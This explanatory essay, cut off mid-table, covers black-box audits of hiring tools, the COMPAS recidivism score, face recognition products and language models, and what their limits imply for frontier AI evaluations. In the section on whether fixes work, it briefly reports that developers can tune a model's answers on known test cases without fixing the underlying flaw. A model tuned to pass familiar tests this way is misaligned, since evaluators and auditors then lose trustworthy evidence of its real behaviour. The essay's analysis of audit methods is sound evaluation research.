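# What outside-only algorithmic audits caught and missed, and what that implies for frontier model evaluations

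## What is an outside-only audit?

An outside-only audit, or black-box audit, is an examination of an automated system by people who can see only its outputs, not its code, its training data or its maker's internal records. They send it inputs, buy the service it runs or collect public records of its decisions, and infer from the results how it treats people. Academics, journalists and civil-rights groups have examined criminal risk scores, face recognition products, advertising platforms and hiring software this way, usually because the companies offered no other access. Outside testers of the most capable AI models often work under the same limits.

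*Auditing Algorithms: Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In* (Metaxa et al., 2021) describes the general method as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" to draw conclusions about how the algorithm works and what effects it has. The method comes from social science rather than accounting.

### The audit study

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the audit study to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination that no civil-rights statute yet prohibited. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audit studies. Testers of different races, matched as closely as possible in other respects, looked for homes, and researchers compared how they fared.

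Researchers use matched testers because a racial gap in survey data might come from race or from something the employer saw but the survey didn't record. Live testers reduce this doubt but don't eliminate it. Two people differ in many small ways, and testers who know the study's purpose may unintentionally produce the result they expect.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used invented résumés instead of testers. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. They randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one résumé of each strength and a distinctively white name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each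 name suggested. They discarded names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents did not associate with Black people.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, only the name can explain the gap of 3.2 percentage points. That gap was as large as the increase in callbacks associated with about eight more years of experience.

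The result is strong but narrow. The two economists noted that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that a name only suggests race, and that newspaper advertisements are only one route to a job. The first limit matters a good deal. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring studies of this kind, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

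### From employers to software

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the design to internet platforms. The housing researchers of the 1970s wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas an auditor of Google's search engine is studying Google itself. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected the work to resemble investigative reporting more than a survey, and expected companies to resist it.

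The résumé experiment carries over to language models almost unchanged. It is a paired test, in which the auditor submits two cases that differ in only one respect and compares the outcomes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran it on 14 large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they built four pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to call the candidate.

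The gap depends only on split pairs, in which the two candidates get different answers, because the other pairs cancel out. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the white name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to judge whether chance could produce such a split. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of split pairs, and here it is about 186. If names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Of the 13 later models, none showed a significant gap in favour of white names, and nine showed a significant gap in favour of Black names, the largest being 3.01 points.

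The meaning of a paired test's result depends on what differs within the pair. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five language models estimate a salary for every version. In both of the recruiter roles they tried, each model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions differed in honorific, name, pronouns and descriptive wording (a "technical lead" against a "people manager"), so the gap alone couldn't show whether the models responded to gender or to the descriptions. Keita and colleagues had to run a further experiment on 300 résumés, varying the gender markers and the descriptions separately. Where they could detect an effect of name, honorific and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

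### How outsiders collect evidence

Direct queries are the simplest source. The auditor sends requests to a website or a programming interface and records what comes back. The result is a description unless the auditor varies the requests by design, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiment. Sandvig and colleagues cite a journalist who queried Netflix's web addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.

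To audit systems that tailor their output to each user, researchers need test accounts, called sock puppets. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used scripts that posed as YouTube users and recorded what the site recommended to them. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built online profiles associated with particular demographic groups. Researchers control everything about the invented user, but they have to feed the platform false data. Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid automated access, and in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues thought such accounts would probably also cause legal problems under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

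An auditor can also become a customer. An auditor who buys advertisements gets the platform's own report of who saw them. One who pays for a face recognition product can run it on photographs of known people, much as the American Civil Liberties Union did with Amazon's. As a customer, the auditor tests the product as it is sold, including its default settings.

Public records cover real decisions about real people and sometimes include what happened to those people afterwards, which an audit with invented applicants cannot measure. Journalists used such records to examine the COMPAS recidivism score. But an auditor using records manipulates nothing, and so has to rule out every other difference between the people compared as an explanation for the result.

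Users can also donate their data. The Markup, a news organisation, recruited a panel of people who installed a custom browser that tracked their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Such data reflects real use, but a panel with few members of a group will reveal little about how the platform treats that group. Sandvig and colleagues also expected people to be reluctant to share data about their health or money.

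*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits. Thirty scraped output directly, 16 drew on crowds of users, 12 used sock puppets, and only four examined code.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort what an auditor may see into four kinds of access. Applied to a language model that screens résumés, they look like this:

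| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | A "yes" for one candidate and a "no" for an identical one with another name |
| Gray-box | Outputs plus some intermediate information, such as the probabilities behind them | A "yes" at 95% for one candidate and at 60% for the other |
| White-box | Weights (the numbers the model learned), activations (the values it computes as it runs) and architecture | Whether an internal signal for gender feeds into the decision |
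| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results | The past hiring decisions the model learned from, and whether the company already knew of a gap |

Even the small step to gray-box access can matter. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of Gao and colleagues' pairs, so those pairs contributed nothing to the estimate. Each of them could have contributed if the audit had used the model's answer probabilities, which can differ even when the answers match.

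White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate because someone with all the documents and data may still be unable to query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides access into finer categories than Casper and colleagues do. Its table starts with query interfaces, versions of a model with minimal safety measures, and fine-tuning (further training by the auditor). It also lists computing records, board minutes, staff interviews and user complaints, so it covers the company as well as the model. It counts training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. Their classification is more useful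 here, because a company can share either the weights or the training data without the other.

Researchers disagree about how much deeper access adds. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. But Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading a platform's code would reveal much, since harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data.

### Measuring a disparity

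Suppose a tool flags applicants it predicts will quit within a year, and the employer rejects everyone flagged. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would in fact quit. The tool flags 40 people in group A, of whom 35 would quit and 5 would stay. It flags 50 in group B, of whom 35 would quit and 15 would stay.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here 60% for A and 50% for B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so B's is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate adverse impact. This tool passes, but the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, taken together, would have failed with a ratio of 6.45 / 9.65, or 0.67.

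The false positive rate here is the share of people who would have stayed but whom the system wrongly flags. It is 5 / 50, or 10%, for group A and 15 / 50, or 30%, for group B. A worker who would have stayed is therefore three times as likely to lose the job because of a wrong flag in group B as in group A, and the impact ratio does not show this difference.

An outside auditor can compute an impact ratio from just the decisions and each person's group membership. The auditor also needs to know each person's true outcome to compute a false positive rate, but in hiring, not even the employer knows whether a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job.

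The official standing of such yardsticks may change. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. The commission is the US agency that enforces the law on workplace discrimination.

### Frontier model evaluations

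A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count models up to a year behind the state of the art. An evaluation of a frontier model is a structured test of what it can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack or whether users can get it to break its safety rules. The tester is often looking for a single dangerous behaviour, whereas the auditor of a hiring tool looks for a difference between averages.

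Developers run many of these evaluations themselves. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run others, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside evaluation of a leading proprietary model that had used more than black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessors still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who grant more access usually do so by private contract, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff, can see far more.

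### Four questions for an audit

Sandvig and colleagues describe an old airline case that shows why it helps to separate certain questions. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that listed flights from many carriers. Travel agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often one of American's, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Outsiders could therefore establish from the screen alone that a fault existed.

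They could not establish its cause in the same way, because a sorting rule not meant to favour American might have had the same effect. The explanation came from inside the company, when its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that it had built the system to favour American's flights.

An auditor who asks about cause may be asking which part of the input changes the output, or why the system responds as it does. Repeated querying can answer the first question, as Keita and colleagues showed by separating names from descriptions. On the second, Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training explain why newer models stopped favouring white names. They did not observe that training, and their explanation remains a hypothesis.

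Measuring how widespread a fault is requires a different kind of sample. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 companies. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation across companies of 1.9 points. The average gap between men and women was insignificant, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points. A researcher who tested only one company could therefore have found a gap far from the average.

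The last question is whether a fix works. In SABRE's case, regulators ordered reservation systems in 1984 to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked, so that outsiders could check the rule itself. Without such disclosure, an auditor can only rerun the test. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, with no significant gap in 2026. But Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test can adjust a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw, so a clean result on a familiar test is weaker evidence than one on cases the developer has never seen.

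## What did the audit of the COMPAS recidivism score show?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial scoring tool that American courts, jails and probation services use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and more often underestimated the risk of white defendants. The reporters worked from public records and never saw the software.

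### How ProPublica joined scores to arrests

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County for their outside audit because it is large, it used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office answered a records request with the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial.

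The reporters then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, up to April 1, 2016, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Clerks had sometimes mistyped a name or birth date, so some scores were matched to the wrong person's record. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found an error rate of 3.75%.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high together as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its user guide that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It dropped people without usable case records and meant to drop those without two years of follow-up. That left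 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate for Black defendants, the share of those who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk label, was 805 / (990 + 805), or 45%. Their false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was 532 / (532 + 1,369), or 28%. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have had a low score.

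The gap does not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff. When it counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before. COMPAS's separate score for violent crime showed a similar gap, with rates of 38% and 18%.

ProPublica also used a regression to estimate how a defendant's race related to the score after adjusting for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending. It calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. This result has held up less well than the error rates.

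### The case that the score was fair

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. The company's short summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe focused on what the label tells someone reading it, which is measured by the positive predictive value, the share of people labeled higher-risk who reoffend. In ProPublica's own counts, this was 1,369 / 2,174, or 63%, for Black defendants and 505 / 854, or 59%, for white defendants, so the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

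Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded, independently of the company, that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. They reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 defendants from the two groups and compared people in the same risk category. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black people were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk and 73% and 75% for high risk. Once their regression included the score, race added no significant information about who would reoffend. The rates differed more for violent crime, where 38% of high-risk white defendants and 47% of high-risk Black defendants were later arrested for a violent offence.

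Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, and that Broward County had a different COMPAS scale for pretrial failures. That is a fair complaint about the county, but it doesn't undermine the audit, since ProPublica tested the scores the county was giving to pretrial defendants. Another objection was that COMPAS estimates probabilities, so splitting its output into right and wrong predictions misreads it. But Flores and colleagues also computed error rates from the same data, and found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white ones.

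### Why both sides can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. For any one group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N, pN people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

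Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool correctly flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first.

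In ProPublica's data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. A designer can equalise the error rates, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group, but a higher-risk label will then imply a different probability of reoffending in each group.

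The difference in base rates does not explain the whole gap, however. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants. With ProPublica's counts, the formula splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in false negative rates, and 0.85 from the slightly better PPV for Black defendants, which lowers the ratio. The 1.38 reflects that, at this cutoff, COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants among those who did reoffend.

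The same arithmetic shows a mistake in ProPublica's technical response to Northpointe. ProPublica cited likelihood ratios, the rate at which a tool flags reoffenders divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score should raise the estimated chance of reoffending, and that estimate started lower for white defendants.

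Which measure matters depends on more than arithmetic. A judge deciding about one person wants to know how likely someone with that label is to reoffend, which is Northpointe's measure. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, and Chouldechova showed that a difference in this rate can lead to unequal penalties. If everyone labeled higher-risk gets a longer penalty, the average gap between Black and white people who would not reoffend is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year in jail, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black people in this group spend about 11 more weeks in jail on average.

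Both measures also depend on arrests. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and an equal PPV is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Court and jail records include only offences the authorities knew about, so nobody could correct for this using the Broward data.

### What the records could not reveal

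The sheriff's office supplied the scores without an explanation of how they were calculated. Shortly before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of its formula, including that it used education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. ProPublica could therefore measure the gap but not trace it to particular inputs. Auditors of a health-risk algorithm, who knew what it was trained to predict, later traced a racial gap to that target.

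Outsiders often wrongly assumed that all 137 COMPAS questions fed the risk score. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, corrected this in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, explaining that most of the questions identify a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

ProPublica's audit compared group averages, so it also could not find errors in individual cases. A prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that he noticed the error only after the decision and could not show that it had changed his score, because he didn't know how much the answer counted.

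### Rebuilding the formula from outside

Rudin, Wang and Coker, then at Duke University, tried to recover part of the formula from the scores themselves. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as an equation:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

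The guide does not give the weights w. Each of the last three terms combines answers to several questions, and the researchers had only some of those answers. They could compute eight of the nine items on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on work and education. For the general recidivism score, they had all four items on criminal involvement and none of the ten on drug use.

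To isolate age despite these gaps, they looked at the lowest score anyone received at each age. People with these scores should have no earlier arrests and no other risk factors, so that age alone determines their score. If the guide's equation were right, the lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but they fell on a bent one. For the general score, each additional year lowered the raw score (the value before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale) by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

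Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left. Criminal history predicted it poorly, which suggested that COMPAS gave little weight to a person's record. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 points. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

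They also argued that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed the wrong relationship between age and score. The preprint describes the assumed relationship as a straight line, but ProPublica's published table uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33, so adjusting crudely for age could leave a difference that looks like an effect of race.

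Age can produce unequal error rates without any secret formula. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. COMPAS's gap was about 21 points, so age could explain much of that gap without explaining all of it. The small gain from adding race also doesn't rule out a racial difference in average scores, because scores vary widely within each group.

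Some results remained ambiguous. One man with 40 prior charges, including armed robbery and battery on a police officer, had the lowest possible violence score. Rudin and colleagues suspected missing or mistyped inputs, since the guide lists nothing except age that could offset such a record. But ProPublica had matched people to criminal records by name and birth date, which linked some people to the wrong record, and an outsider could not distinguish that error from a bad input. In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

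Two company researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote them as calling the guide's equation "clearly informal" and transformations of the variables beyond the guide's scope, which came close to conceding the point about age. But the reply damaged the reconstruction on criminal history, because it disclosed that COMPAS counts past arrests, while the outsiders had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues reran the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear, and they thought cleaner data might recover it. Criminal history had appeared to play a weak role at least partly because they didn't know how the company defined one input.

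Every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process, as the company also pointed out, but the people being scored do not.

### An error in ProPublica's own data

ProPublica published its data and code, and the Broward file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Nobody publicly identified a basic flaw in it for three years, until Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by the date of their score. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these people only if they had not reoffended, which left 998 reoffenders in the file who should have been excluded.

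Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect differs from one measure to the next:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

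The 998 extra people all reoffended, so they cannot change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. They barely change the false negative rates, because their mix of low and higher scores was much the same as that of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands.

ProPublica's statement that 61% of people with a higher-risk label reoffended does not hold, since the corrected figure is 52%. The correction also weakens the defence of COMPAS a little. The difference in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants grows from four to six percentage points, and about half of the white defendants with a higher-risk label did not reoffend. Northpointe and Flores et al. had both used ProPublica's files without noticing the error. Barenstein could find it because the data were public, but no outsider could check Northpointe's development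 data in the same way.

### Use and validation since 2016

Courts kept using COMPAS after the controversy. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously held that judges may consider it at sentencing within certain limits, a ruling that equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* cites in the tool's favour. The court required reports containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret. ProPublica's audit covered the scores but not what judges did with them, so it is less clear how much the scores change decisions. Barenstein cites a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill, which used the same data and found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between risk categories.

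In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a New Mexico jail, Severson (2026) writes that hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, citing publications from 2009 and 2019, and that its weights are still proprietary. Severson analysed 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024 to see whether the jail's COMPAS classifications predicted misconduct in custody. The report cannot show whether the racial gap in Broward County persists elsewhere, because ProPublica studied a different outcome and Severson's planned breakdowns were by age and sex. Jackson and Mendoza, who had answered Rudin and colleagues on the company's behalf, did the jail's previous validation in 2020.

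## What did tests of face recognition products catch and miss?

An auditor of face recognition software knows the right answers from the start because the test photographs show known people, whereas ProPublica had to wait two years to learn whether a COMPAS score was right. Such tests have caught large differences in error rates between groups. Auditors can learn less from them about the harm from police use, which also depends on how strict a match the police require, how good their photographs are and how carefully officers check the result.

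### Gender Shades

In spring 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one and 86% of the other. Only about 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government set, were darker-skinned women.

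The auditors therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The auditors labelled people by skin type rather than race, because skin colour varies widely within racial categories, which themselves differ between countries. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the auditors counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

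They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group whose gender each product got wrong.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
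| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An average hides such a gap because it weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the test set. With the same four error rates, Microsoft's product would have had an overall error rate of only 2.2% on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, 59% of whom were lighter-skinned men. Error rates by gender or skin type alone also understate the problem. Microsoft's product was wrong about 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

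Differences between the parliaments' photographs can't fully explain the gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which might have caused errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were the most consistent. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

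The auditors could not establish the cause. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the products' training data, but none of the companies had disclosed what data they used.

### The effect of naming companies

The auditors sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They compared the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups:

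| | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (named) | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, which improved most on darker-skinned women. The re-audit therefore shows that companies could shrink the gap within months, but it does not prove that public naming made them do it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might have improved just as fast from a worse start. The two were also an odd comparison group, since Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. And the named companies had all received a private warning, so the effect of the publicity can't be separated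 from the effect of the warning. Better evidence that the audit mattered is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates.

IBM disputed the size of the remaining problem. In its own version of the test, the new product was wrong about only 3.46% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The auditors counted every answer, but IBM counted only those with a confidence score above 99%, so its figure applies only to customers who discard the rest. Raji and Buolamwini accepted that future audits should take confidence thresholds into account. But in the first audit, Microsoft's and Face++'s products had returned only a label, without a confidence score, so neither customers nor auditors could have applied a stricter threshold to them.

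The auditors had not shared their photographs, but the paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set and tune its product to it. Raji and Buolamwini therefore recommended a further test on a different balanced set.

### Classifying, matching and searching

A product that guesses gender assigns one photograph to a category. Face recognition software instead converts each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. One-to-one matching compares two photographs, for example to unlock a phone. One-to-many searching compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a database.

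In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. They objected that people widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

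Most of these algorithms also performed unequally across groups, but in a different pattern. The rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of one person, usually varied by less than a factor of three. False positive rates for East Asian faces were among the highest overall, but they were low in a number of algorithms from Chinese developers.

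Using different photographs could even reverse a result. Black and white people had the lowest false negative rates in American police mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others in lower-quality photographs from border crossings. An auditor with only one of these collections would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a continuing series of tests with results last updated in March 2025, explains why false negatives and false positives behave differently. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin can create a racial gap. False positives vary between groups even when every photograph is excellent, because an algorithm may give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another. Better cameras would therefore reduce false negatives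 but leave much of the gap in false positives.

A good result in one-to-one matching may also mean little in a search. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers three times in 100,000, and a search consists of N independent comparisons. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^N

This is about 3% for a database of 1,000 people and 95% for one of 100,000. A police force would therefore need a much stricter threshold for a search than for a comparison of two photographs. NIST also cautions that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so their errors can only be measured by testing actual searches. In searches of a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST (2019) found that not all algorithms produced the racial gap in false positives, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

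The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects to reading too much into the worst results, because NIST tests whatever developers submit and the weaker algorithms are less likely to reach the market. Grother and colleagues had acknowledged that they were testing prototypes, and advised anyone running a face recognition system to test its algorithm on their own images.

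### A British police algorithm

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, commissioned a test of one such system. British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They run around 25,000 searches a month, typically with images from security cameras, phones or social media.

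The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

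When the volunteer was in the database, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. By that measure the algorithm was nearly perfect for every group. But if the person sought is not in the database and there is no threshold, every candidate is wrong. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of search at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Finds the true match | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
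|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
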